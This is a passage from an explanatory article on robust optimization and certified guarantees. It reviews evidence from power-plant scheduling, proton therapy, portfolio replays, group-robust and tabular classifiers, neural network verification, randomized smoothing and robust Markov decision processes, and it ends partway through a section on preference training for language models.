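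| Center and shape of the set | How far similar estimates were off in the past | Whether the new estimate is similar |
| Objective and constraints | Whether decisions that scored well had harmful effects that someone measured | Whether anything important is still missing |

Tests in the middle column can reject an assumption more easily than they can confirm it. A single past value outside a range refutes the claim that the range covers everything, but finding every past value inside doesn't prove the claim, because a sample can miss rare events. For feedback, the analyst also has to find out why the data changed. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect whether the predictions themselves caused a drift in the data. A bank could test this directly by charging some randomly chosen applicants the standard rate, because a difference in defaults between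 similar applicants would then show the effect of the rate. The test would only measure the effect of the rates the bank tried on the borrowers it had at the time.

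## Do protected decisions do better in practice?

The most direct way to judge a protected decision is to compare it with an ordinary one on cases that neither was fitted to. In a simulation, researchers generate those cases from a distribution they chose. In a replay, they compute decisions from older records and score them on later ones. In live use, someone acts on the decision, and this is the most convincing test because it includes harms and reactions that nobody modelled. But a grid operator, for example, can run only one schedule on a given day and never sees what the other would have cost, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and replays.

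### Starting power plants a day ahead

Many power plants take hours to start, so grid operators decide the day before which plants will run, then set their exact output on the day. Operators traditionally plan for a forecast of demand and keep some capacity in reserve, but that reserve can be in the wrong place. For example, 100 megawatts of spare capacity north of a full transmission line can't help when demand rises south of it.

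In 2013, Bertsimas and four co-authors, three of them at the grid operator ISO New England, published a robust method for choosing which power plants to run. The chosen plants must be able to meet every pattern of demand across the network that the uncertainty set contains. Each plant's output is an adjustable decision, which the operator sets once demand is known. Bertsimas and his co-authors reported economic and operational advantages over the traditional reserve in simulations of the New England system.

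ISO New England's *ISO-NE's research recognized internationally by INFORMS* (2015) describes the work as research the operator is investing in. According to a notice on the website of ESIG, a group of power-system specialists, the operator is putting the method into practice in its Do Not Exceed limits, which cap the output of wind farms at what the grid can absorb. This is evidence of live use. The notice also mentions sizable savings, but these are the operator's claim about its own software. Comparing actual costs and shortages before and after the change would provide stronger evidence.

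The 2013 method's certificate assumes that the operator sets each hour's output knowing the demand for the whole day, whereas real operators learn it hour by hour. Suppose a slow plant can change its output by at most 50 megawatts an hour, and a fast plant can produce anything from 0 to 60 megawatts. Demand is 100 at 5 pm and will be either 30 or 200 at 6 pm. To meet a demand of 30, the slow plant must be at 80 or less at 5 pm. To meet a demand of 200, it must be at 90 or more. An operator who knew the 6 pm demand an hour ahead could meet it in either case, so the method would certify these two plants. A real operator has to set the 5 pm output without knowing the 6 pm demand, and would fail to meet it in at least one of the two cases.

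In *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem*, Lorca, Sun and colleagues (2015) instead plan in many stages, using simplified affine rules. In simulations on a standard 118-node test grid and a real 2,736-node power system, their schedules significantly outperformed both ordinary and earlier robust schedules in cost and reliability. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the earlier method, so this isn't an independent check, but it shows that a more realistic model of what operators know can improve schedules more than a larger uncertainty set.

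### Aiming a proton beam

A proton beam releases most of its energy just before it stops, so doctors can use it to treat a tumour and spare the tissue behind it. If the tissue in front is denser than estimated from the scan, the beam stops too early. The patient may also lie a few millimetres out of position.

With X-rays, planners handle such errors by treating a margin around the tumour. One common formula sets the margin at 2.5 times the typical systematic error, which repeats at every session, plus 0.7 times the typical random error, which partly averages out. If both errors are 1 millimetre, the margin is 3.2 millimetres. *A Review of the Robust Optimization Process and Advances with Monte Carlo* explains that this works because an X-ray dose stays almost the same in space when the patient moves. A proton dose changes. Several proton beams may also each deliver an uneven dose, and these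 doses add up to an even one only if they line up, so the nominal plan depends on a precise fit between large contributions, as the nominal antenna did.

A robust plan has to deliver an acceptable dose in every scenario on a list. *Comparison of linear and nonlinear programming approaches* uses a typical list of eight scenarios for five patients. In six of them, the patient is 3 millimetres (5 for prostate cancer) out of position, in either direction along one of three axes. In the other two, the beam travels 3.5 percent too far or not far enough, which is about 5 millimetres for a beam that should stop after 15 centimetres.

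*The Comprehensive Comparison of PPTV-Based IMPT Optimization versus Robust Optimization* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared robust plans with margin-based ones for cancers of the head and neck, chest and abdomen. The tumour dose varied less under errors with the robust plans, and in the head and neck cases the highest doses to the brainstem and spinal cord were lower. *Benefits of robust optimization in comparison with PTV‐based planning approach* (Kiselev, Chernyaev and colleagues, 2025) examined a different source of error, fluctuations in beam position, in eight patients, and its results also favoured robust planning.

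Robust planning is in clinical use, but these comparisons are simulations on real patients' scans. They measure the calculated dose, which only partly determines whether the tumour disappears and what side effects the treatment has.

Some tests are also less demanding than they look. Sahoo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Study of usefulness of PTV in improving the robustness of IMPT plans*, optimized plans for eight scenarios and then checked the dose to the tumour in the same eight. This can show which of two plans has the better worst case among those eight, but not how either plan performs under other errors. A patient who is 2 millimetres off along all three axes has moved 3.5 millimetres, further than in any scenario with a 3-millimetre shift along one axis. Unlike the workshop's load, a proton dose isn't linear in the errors, so good results in eight scenarios don't guarantee good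 results in the cases between them.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2019) designed a better test in *Statistical evaluation of worst-case robust optimization intensity-modulated proton therapy plans*. For seven patients with head and neck cancer, they recalculated each plan's dose 625 times with normally distributed errors in position and range. That is enough to cover every combination of five values for each of four errors, and to estimate how often the dose is worse than in the planned worst case.

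### Portfolios against equal weights

An investor who wants to avoid relying on estimates can put the same amount into each asset. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) used past returns to compare this rule with 14 models, most of them designed to reduce the effect of estimation error. None was consistently better than equal weights across the seven datasets. An earlier version, *How Inefficient is the 1/N Asset-Allocation Strategy?*, found a similar result across ten datasets, with particular attention to models that account for estimation and model error.

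Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the replay on six datasets that run to 2023, so they include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Each month, they computed every portfolio from the previous ten years of returns, held it for a month and subtracted transaction costs. The table gives some of their Sharpe ratios, which divide the average monthly return above the risk-free rate by its standard deviation. The mean-variance portfolio is the textbook optimum for an investor who weighs average return against variance. The dataset in the last column consists of 20 portfolios of US shares sorted by company size and book value, the market, and three portfolios that track known patterns in returns.

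| Portfolio | US sectors | US industries | Countries | Sorted US shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, scored on the data used to choose it | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Mean-variance, scored on later returns | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Equal weights | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Equal contributions to risk | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

In the first three columns, the mean-variance portfolio looks far better than equal weights on the data used to choose it but does worse on later returns, as expected from the optimizer's curse. For US industries, its certainty equivalent, which is the average return minus half the variance, was minus 142 percent a month. A figure this low is possible only because the strategy can borrow and bet against assets without limit. When Gelmini and Uberti prohibited bets against assets, the figure rose to 0.66 percent, still below the 0.84 percent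 for equal weights.

The last column is an exception, since the mean-variance portfolio has more than twice the Sharpe ratio of equal weights. But its certainty equivalent was only 0.34 percent a month, compared with 0.80 percent for equal weights, so even here which portfolio did better depends on the measure. None of the 13 alternatives to equal weights had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio on all six datasets. Of the 78 comparisons (13 strategies on six datasets), 22 favoured the alternative at the 10 percent significance level. Equal contributions to risk, which puts less money in more volatile assets, did significantly better than equal weights on three datasets, more than any other strategy, but significantly worse on another.

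None of the 13 strategies has an ambiguity set or a certificate, so the replays are only indirect evidence about distributionally robust portfolios. But a robust investor with almost no trust in the data would hold roughly equal weights, as in the simulated market of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. On this reading, the replays support protection against estimation error, but they also show that beating the mean-variance portfolio isn't enough to justify a more elaborate robust portfolio, since equal weights do that without using any data.

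Claims that a rule beats equal weights also need checking. Bowei Li re-examines 13 rules claimed to do so and warns of selection bias from testing on only a few datasets. If many researchers try many rules on a few datasets and publish the winners, the optimizer's curse applies to the choice of rule.

### Protecting the worst group

A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can be accurate on average and still fail for a particular group. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly matching the bird to its habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A classifier that relies on the background instead of the bird gets most of the pictures right but misclassifies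 those 56.

Their method, group distributionally robust optimization, uses an ambiguity set that contains every mixture of the groups in the training data. The average loss over a mixture can't exceed the loss of its worst group, so the worst-case expected loss is simply the largest group loss:

max over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[loss] = max over groups g of E_g[loss].

Training then minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. The developer has to know the group of each training example, but the classifier doesn't need group labels after training.

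Sagawa and colleagues also trained models to classify hair colour in celebrity portraits, where blond men are rare, and to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are a misleading clue. They trained each model either for the usual time or for a shorter, fixed time. The table shows the accuracy for the worst group, in percent.

| Task and training time | Ordinary, training data | Ordinary, new data | Robust, training data | Robust, new data |
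|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, usual | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Birds, short | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour, usual | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Hair colour, short | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Sentences, usual | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Sentences, short | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With the usual training time, protection helped only with the birds. These networks are large enough to memorize the training data, including the rare groups. The training loss is then negligible for every group, so the robust objective has nothing to improve, although the networks still fail on new members of the rare groups. Stopping early prevents memorization, and the two objectives then produce very different classifiers. A strong penalty on the size of the network's coefficients had a similar effect on the two image tasks.

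The rows for short training exaggerate the gain, because stopping early hurts the ordinary bird and hair classifiers. Comparing the best ordinary and best robust results for each task is fairer. The robust classifier is then ahead by 26 points for birds, 47 for hair colour and 12 for sentences, while its average accuracy is 1 to 4 points lower. These are large improvements, but the researchers knew in advance which groups would cause trouble.

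### New hospitals, cameras and years

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications and scored every classifier on cases from a shifted distribution. The table gives six of the ten results. The scores are accuracies in percent, except for the animals, where the score is a measure of correct identification averaged over all species.

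| Task | What is new | Ordinary | Group robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic online comments | Nothing, but only the worst demographic group counts | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Tumours in tissue samples | Hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animals in photographs | Cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Treatments of cells | Laboratory batch | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Year, and only the worst region counts | 32.3 | 30.8 |
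| Product reviews | Reviewers, and the score is for the worst tenth | 53.8 | 53.3 |

Group robust training scored higher on only one of the ten datasets, the comments. It scored lower on the other nine, although the difference on the tumour dataset was much smaller than the variation between repeated training runs.

These results depend largely on whether the ambiguity set contains the shift that occurs. For the comments, the new data has the same groups as the training data, so the set contains the shift. A new hospital isn't a mixture of the old ones. It may prepare its samples differently, and focusing on the hardest old hospitals may not help with that. In the satellite images, the accuracy gap between regions appeared only in later years, so nothing in the training data would have led the method to protect the region that later did worst.

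Even the success with the comments may have little to do with the worst-case calculation. Koh and colleagues also tried two methods that look for patterns shared by all groups, and these reached 65.6 and 66.3 percent. They attribute those gains to showing the minority group's comments more often during training. Repeating rare examples may therefore account for about 10 of the 14 points.

### When the same inputs mean something else

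Credit scoring, medical diagnosis and many other important predictions use tables of data about people, but *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that researchers had paid little attention to distribution shifts in such data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues compared 22 methods, including distributionally robust ones, on US census data and traffic records. They trained the models in one place or period and tested them in another.

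A model can lose accuracy in a new place or period through two kinds of change. In an input shift, the mix of people changes, for example because the new state has more pensioners. In a relation shift, people with the same recorded characteristics have different outcomes. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of places or periods, and in 87 percent of those pairs a relation shift accounted for more than half of the drop.

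In one example, a model predicted from census records whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Trained in California, it was right for 81.7 percent of Californians but only 71.4 percent of people in Puerto Rico, and 89 percent of the drop came from a relation shift. Liu and colleagues then added a column on how well each person speaks English. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7 percent, and the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The relation had seemed to change because the table lacked a variable that matters far more in one place than in the other. Liu and colleagues call this case study an illustration, not a rigorous analysis, but adding the column improved accuracy more than most changes to the training method did.

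The robust methods in the study were sensitive to their settings, and no method ranked highest across all the shifts. Choosing the settings on the original data helps little when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Across thousands of configurations, accuracy in California explained only 19 percent of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. Cross-validating the radius has the same problem, because it selects the radius that works best on the original distribution.

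In August 2025, Liu and colleagues revised the study to cover 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and again found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) also describes robust methods as ineffective for real shifts in tabular data. Its method adapts models using a few labelled cases from the new place, 32 in one comparison. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a small amount of data from the new distribution helps a lot. For changes over time, *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) points to evidence that combining several models makes predictions more robust, which also requires no ambiguity set.

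### Cases that don't fit

So far, protection has helped when the uncertainty set described the errors that occurred, but helped little when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed in a way the set did not include. Some results contradict this pattern.

Liu and colleagues constructed an input shift in which people aged 25 or under made up 80 percent of the training cases but only 20 percent of the test cases. The relation between inputs and outcomes stayed the same and accounted for none of the 11.2-point loss of accuracy. An ambiguity set can easily contain such a change in proportions, yet the robust methods still lost much of their accuracy.

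The size of the set may be the reason. The modified χ² divergence between the two age mixes is 0.6²/0.8 + 0.6²/0.2 = 2.25. A ball of this radius contains the shift and every other reweighting of the same size. For a classifier that is wrong in 20 percent of cases, the worst distribution in the ball gives those cases four times their weight, which raises the error rate to 80 percent. Protecting against that distribution means focusing on the people who are hardest to classify, who may not be the older ones. If the analyst knows that only the age mix can change, a set containing just the mixtures of the two age groups covers the same shift with far fewer irrelevant distributions. Sagawa and colleagues defined their set by groups for this reason.

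Protection can also work when the uncertainty set is much too small. The robust antennas tolerated errors 20 times larger than they were designed for, because guarding against small errors had already removed their reliance on cancellation. So it matters more whether protection removes the weakness that makes errors harmful than whether the set contains the error that eventually occurs.

In other cases no training method can help much. Koh and colleagues studied records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Predictions of who had one were much less accurate for some racial groups and places than for others. Training on the groups with the worst results didn't reduce the differences, and they suspect that the records are noisier for these groups, perhaps because of biased policing. The bounds of Li and colleagues contain a term for this situation,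 the change in the lowest loss any decision can reach, and neither a radius nor a target reduces it.

### Did the bound hold?

Almost all of these studies test whether the protected decision performed better, which can happen even when its certificate is false. Sagawa and colleagues didn't offer the worst group's accuracy on the training data as a certificate, but a developer might use it as one. For hair colour with the usual training time, that accuracy was 100 percent, but it fell to 41.1 percent on new data. With short training, the training accuracies for birds and hair colour were lower bounds on the accuracies on new data. For sentences, the robust classifier beat the ordinary one by 12 points but fell short of the 83.3 percent it had reached on the training data, so the bound failed despite the improvement.

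Researchers can settle this question easily in simulations such as the portfolio experiment, because they know the true distribution. In live use, someone has to write down the bound before acting and compare it with the result afterwards.

Suppose a grid operator's schedule comes with a cost limit that should hold on 99 percent of days. Costs would then exceed the limit on about four days a year. If the claim is true and the days are independent, the probability of eight or more such days in a year is only about 3 percent, so a year with eight would be good reason to doubt the claim. The average cost for that year could still be lower than under the old method.

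The operator should also record whether demand stayed inside the uncertainty set on each day the limit failed. If it did, there is a mistake in the model or the calculation, because the proof covers every such day. If it didn't, the set was too small, and how far demand fell outside it shows by how much. A single expensive day doesn't refute a certificate for an expected cost, so the operator has to compare that bound with the average cost over many days and allow for sampling error.

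## Can learned models carry worst-case guarantees?

The classifiers trained on birds, hospital samples and census records came without certificates, so researchers could judge them only by their results. Certifying a neural network is harder than certifying a production plan. Each unit in a typical network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation called a ReLU. Each ReLU can put a bend in the network's function, and with many bends the output can rise and fall repeatedly as the input changes, so a search for the worst input may stop at a local peak. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst input to a ReLU network is NP-hard.

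Developers can train a network on the most harmful input changes that a search finds, but stronger searches later defeated many such defences. A certificate requires either a bound that no input can exceed or a method that avoids the network's nonlinearity.

### Following a range through a network

Suppose a tiny network sets a heater's power from a sensor reading x between −1 and 1. Its two units compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5), and the power is a − 2b. The power must never exceed 0.6.

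The crudest check tracks each unit's range. Since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, the power is at most 1. This bound is correct but useless, because a reaches 1 only when b is 0.5.

Straight lines keep track of such connections. For every reading in the range, a ≤ 0.5(x + 1) and b ≥ 0.25(x − 0.5), so

a − 2b ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − 0.5x + 0.25 = 0.75.

This bound is tighter but still above 0.6, so the next step is to split the range at x = 0, where the first unit bends. For negative readings, both units output zero. For the other readings, a equals x and b ≥ 0.5(x − 0.5), so the power is at most x − x + 0.5 = 0.5. Both cases stay below 0.6, which proves the property. The bound is now exact, because the power is 0.5 at x = 0.5.

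Verification programs do the same for whole networks. They pass lines or ranges from layer to layer, which is called bound propagation, and split the undecided cases, which is called branch and bound. The multipliers 0.25 and 0.5 serve as a dual proof, since any value between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line for b, and the program searches for the best one. The difficulty is the number of cases, which can exceed a billion if 30 units need splitting. Programs avoid most of them by dropping a case as soon as its bound is good enough.

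### What verifiers can prove in 2026

An annual competition measures how many test problems these methods can solve. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 regular sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 24 regular sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, decided 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems within the time limits, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

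A deliberately simple entry searched for counterexamples and then propagated bounds without splitting. It proved only 544 properties, but it also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of splitting doesn't explain the whole gap.

The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be verified allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. One test set includes two transformers, which their designers simplified to make verification feasible. They have at most three layers and 76,000 parameters, compared with billions of parameters in large language models.

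One group of test problems shows how much accuracy can be lost in making a classifier provable. Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify, then gave the winning program up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The program had to prove that the classifier's answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to a stated number of its 255 levels. The table gives percentages of test images.

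| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Proved correct under all changes | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

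Because some images remain undecided, these results don't establish whether the standard network or the wide one is more robust. For changes of 2 levels, the standard network withstands all changes on between 66.0 and 72.6 percent of the images, and the wide one on between 60.3 and 74.6 percent.

A proof of this kind is a guarantee about the finished network, however its developers trained it, but it depends on the verifier being correct. The competition's organizers award 10 points for a right result and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed program, one for the winner and none for the runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

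The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar check for a claim that a property holds, because the programs don't have to submit a proof. If every program wrongly accepted the same property, the mistake could go unnoticed. Some test sets therefore contain hidden counterexamples or problems with known answers, and Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, so a property proved by a tiny margin may fail when the network runs.

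The competition also includes a test on text, which shows how narrow a true certificate can be. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A small network uses 30 of them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The researchers generate rewordings of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains the rewordings' numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers only the small network. It doesn't limit where the language model places a new rewording, which can fall outside the box.

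### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the inside of the network. They add random noise to an image many times, classify every noisy copy, and return the most frequent answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, independently for each colour value. If the network gives the winning answer with probability p greater than one half, then no change to the image of length less than

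σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the network classifies 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as "dog". Then p is at least 0.897 with 99.9 percent confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is 1.26, the certified radius is 0.63. This radius covers changing 100 colour values by 16 of 255 levels each, or all 150,528 values of a typical test photograph by 0.4 of a level each.

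The formula describes the worst case among all networks that answer "dog" for 89.7 percent of the noisy copies of the original image. The worst network is the one for which "dog" loses the most votes when the image shifts by a given amount. It answers "dog" for the noisy images whose probability falls by the largest factor after the shift. That factor depends only on an image's position along the direction of the shift, so the network separates "dog" from other answers with a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. The boundary lies 1.26 standard deviations from the original image. A shift of length 0.5, which is one standard deviation, reduces this distance to 0.26 standard deviations, and "dog" still gets 60 percent of the votes. At a shift of 0.63, its share falls to one half.

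This argument doesn't use the network's architecture, so it works for networks of any size. It also shows that nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the opponent's network would fail just beyond it, though a particular network may withstand much larger changes. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, sampling only shows that p is above 0.9999, so the certified radius can't exceed 3.8σ even for a network that always gives that answer.

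The 99.9 percent confidence level applies to noise that the analyst generates, so the draws are independent and the level is easier to justify than one for market data or weekly sales. In 2019, certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. The method certified correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of the test photographs and at a radius of 3 for 12 percent. Two programs in the 2026 competition also offer probabilistic guarantees, based on conformal prediction, and one program's developers say this approach scales better to large networks than their exact methods.

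The certificate applies to the vote, so a developer who deploys the network without the vote loses the guarantee. Voting with fewer copies makes the system faster, but it declines to answer more often. It declined for 12 percent of the photographs with 100 copies and 1 percent with 10,000.

### Certifying the average loss

Sinha and colleagues seek a bound on the average loss when the data shift, where the shift can be any distribution in a Wasserstein ball. They measure distance by the average squared movement of the data. For a data point z₀ and a penalty λ, they calculate

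φ(z₀) = sup over z of (loss at z − λ‖z − z₀‖²).

The Wasserstein duality introduced earlier implies that if the average squared movement is at most ρ, the expected loss is at most λρ plus the average of φ.

Suppose moving any data point by a distance d raises its loss from 1 to 1 + 2d + 2d². With λ = 4, the most harmful movement is 0.5 and φ is 1.5. If ρ is 0.25, the certificate is 4 × 0.25 + 1.5 = 2.5. This is exact, because moving every point by 0.5 produces that loss. With λ = 1, the penalty grows more slowly than the loss, so φ is infinite.

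The penalty therefore has to curve more steeply than the loss. The expression inside φ then has a single peak, which a simple uphill search can find even for a complicated network. This requirement restricts the method to small or moderate shifts, since a large penalty corresponds to a small ball. It also rules out ReLUs, whose curvature is unbounded at their sharp bends, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as usual.

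The result can guarantee something about the finished model only if the curvature has a proven limit and the bound allows for sampling error. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the curvature at each training point, a check they describe as approximate. Without a proof for the space between those points, the procedure is only a training method motivated by a worst case. Even a valid certificate bounds only the average loss, so the loss on any particular image can still be large.

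### A stable answer can be wrong

A robustness certificate shows that small changes to an image would not change the network's answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct. A network that answers "cat" for every image would have a valid certificate even for a photograph of a dog. Researchers could count the correct answers in the table of certified classifiers because the test images had labels, but a new image has no label to check the answer against.

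Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, try to connect stability with accuracy. Suppose a verifier has proved that the model's output changes by at most L_f per unit of input, and the loss changes by at most L_ℓ per unit of output. They state that if the inputs shift by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, the expected loss rises by at most

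ρ · L_ℓ · L_f.

Such a bound is false as stated, so it does not turn a verification result into a certificate for distribution shift. Suppose a road has ice exactly when the temperature is below zero, and a model always predicts "no ice". Last month, the temperature was 1 degree on 99 percent of days and −1 on the rest, so the model was wrong on 1 percent of days. This month the proportions are reversed, so the model is wrong on 99 percent of days. The formula allows no increase in error, because the relation between temperature and ice hasn't changed and the model's output doesn't depend on temperature, which makes L_f zero.

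The proof wrongly compares the losses at two inputs as if both had the same label. The bound holds if every input keeps its label when it moves, as when someone adds a little noise to a photograph of a dog. Sinha and colleagues build this condition into one version of their method by giving any change of label an infinite transport cost. Otherwise, the bound needs another term for how quickly the labels change between nearby inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1, this term is ρ times the largest change in the label probabilities per unit change in the input. That rate of change depends on the roads and ice, so it cannot be found by analyzing the network.

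Gokavarapu and colleagues also wrongly derive a limit on the slope from a verified range of outputs. A function can stay between 0 and 1 and still go from 0 to 1 when its input changes by a thousandth of a unit, so a verifier has to bound the slope directly.

### Algorithms with learned settings

Certificates are easier to obtain when the learned part is small and the rest is ordinary mathematics. Many optimization programs improve a solution repeatedly, each time moving downhill by the slope times a step size. Developers can learn good step sizes from past problems, but those step sizes may fail on new problems.

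Suppose we use gradient descent to minimize hx²/2, where h is the curvature. A step of size t multiplies the distance from the optimum by |1 − th|. If h was always 1 in the training problems, the learned step size is 1, which reaches the optimum in one step. On a problem with h = 3, the same step size doubles the distance every time. A step size of 0.5 at least halves the distance for every h from 1 to 3, but it needs more steps when h is 1.

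Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, choose step sizes between these extremes by minimizing the worst expected error over a Wasserstein ball around the training problems. In one experiment, the algorithms fit a model to subsets of a credit dataset. On problems like those in training, the algorithms with ordinary learned step sizes solved the most at every accuracy level. Ranjan and colleagues then rescaled the data, which made the objective function curve more sharply. The algorithms with robust step sizes solved every rescaled problem to a relative accuracy of one in a thousand, while those with ordinary step sizes solved almost none, even with more steps.

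Like Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, they prove that the certificate is reliable if the radius is large enough, but the required radius shrinks extremely slowly as the amount of data grows. For ten steps on a smooth problem, they describe each run by 89 numbers, so halving the main part of the radius would take 2⁸⁹ times as much data. They chose the radius in their experiments by cross-validation, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the settings they tested.

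Once a learned algorithm's step sizes are fixed, solving a semidefinite program gives its largest possible error over a class of problems, such as all convex problems with limited curvature and a starting point within a known distance of the optimum. This certificate applies to the deployed algorithm and doesn't depend on the training data, but it doesn't cover problems that curve more sharply than the class allows.

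### Decisions in sequence

A learned system often makes a series of decisions, each affecting the next. The standard model is a Markov decision process. In each state s, the decision maker chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′). A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count less. A policy assigns an action to every state.

In a robust Markov decision process, the probabilities are only known to lie in a set 𝒫(s, a). In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that the best guaranteed value V(s) then satisfies a worst-case version of the Bellman equation:

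V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)].

Suppose a machine earns 10 a week at full speed and has a 10 to 30 percent chance of breaking down each week. At low speed, it earns 7 and has a 5 to 15 percent chance of breaking down. A repair costs 20 and takes a week, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With the middle breakdown probabilities of 20 and 10 percent, a working machine is worth 54.2 at full speed and 47.7 at low speed. With the highest probabilities of 30 and 15 percent, it is worth 36.2 at full speed and 37.9 at low speed, so the robust policy is to run it at low speed.

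This guarantee has a short dual proof too. It uses a value of 37 for a working machine and 13 for a broken one. At low speed, the worst case for a working machine is 7 + 0.9 × (0.85 × 37 + 0.15 × 13) = 37.06, which is at least 37. For a broken machine, it is −20 + 0.9 × 37 = 13.3, which is at least 13. Values that pass this check in every state are lower bounds on what the policy will earn on average.

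The equation relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the worst probabilities for one state and action can occur regardless of the probabilities for the others. Suppose a courier takes a dirt road, which is 3 hours slower in a wet year, and then a river ferry, which is 3 hours slower in a dry year. The real delay never exceeds 3 hours. But a rectangular set includes the case where both legs have their worst weather, so the certificate must allow for a 6-hour delay. The certificate is still true, but it is pessimistic for the same reason as the wholesaler's plan that stocked every town for its own worst case.

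Without rectangularity, the courier can't solve the problem backwards one state at a time, because the worst-case weather at the ferry depends on how much the same weather helps on the road. The best action may also depend on the past, since a slow dirt road reveals that the year is wet. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that, for general sets, even calculating the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard.

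When the states are few enough to list, the robust equation gives a guarantee about the policy as long as the true probabilities lie in the sets. A robot that acts on camera images has far too many states to list, so developers train a network to approximate V. Even if the network satisfies the equation in the states the robot visited during training, it may not do so in others. The equation is therefore only a training method unless someone bounds the network's error in every state.

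### Training language models on uncertain preferences

Developers adapt language models to human preferences by showing people two answers and recording which one they prefer. They can then fit a reward model to these choices and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. To guard against errors in the scores, a developer can use the lowest plausible score for each answer. An answer that scores 9 but may be overrated by up to 4 then loses to one that scores 7 but may be overrated by up to 1.

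The lower score would certify a minimum reward if those limits were correct for every answer, but nobody knows such limits for arbitrary text. Developers can estimate them by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ, but models trained on the same raters' choices may share an error. If the raters consistently favoured long answers, all the models may overrate long answers by similar amounts.

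Another approach, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the recorded choices without a separate reward model. Let m measure how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the original model did. In symbols,

m = β[log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))],

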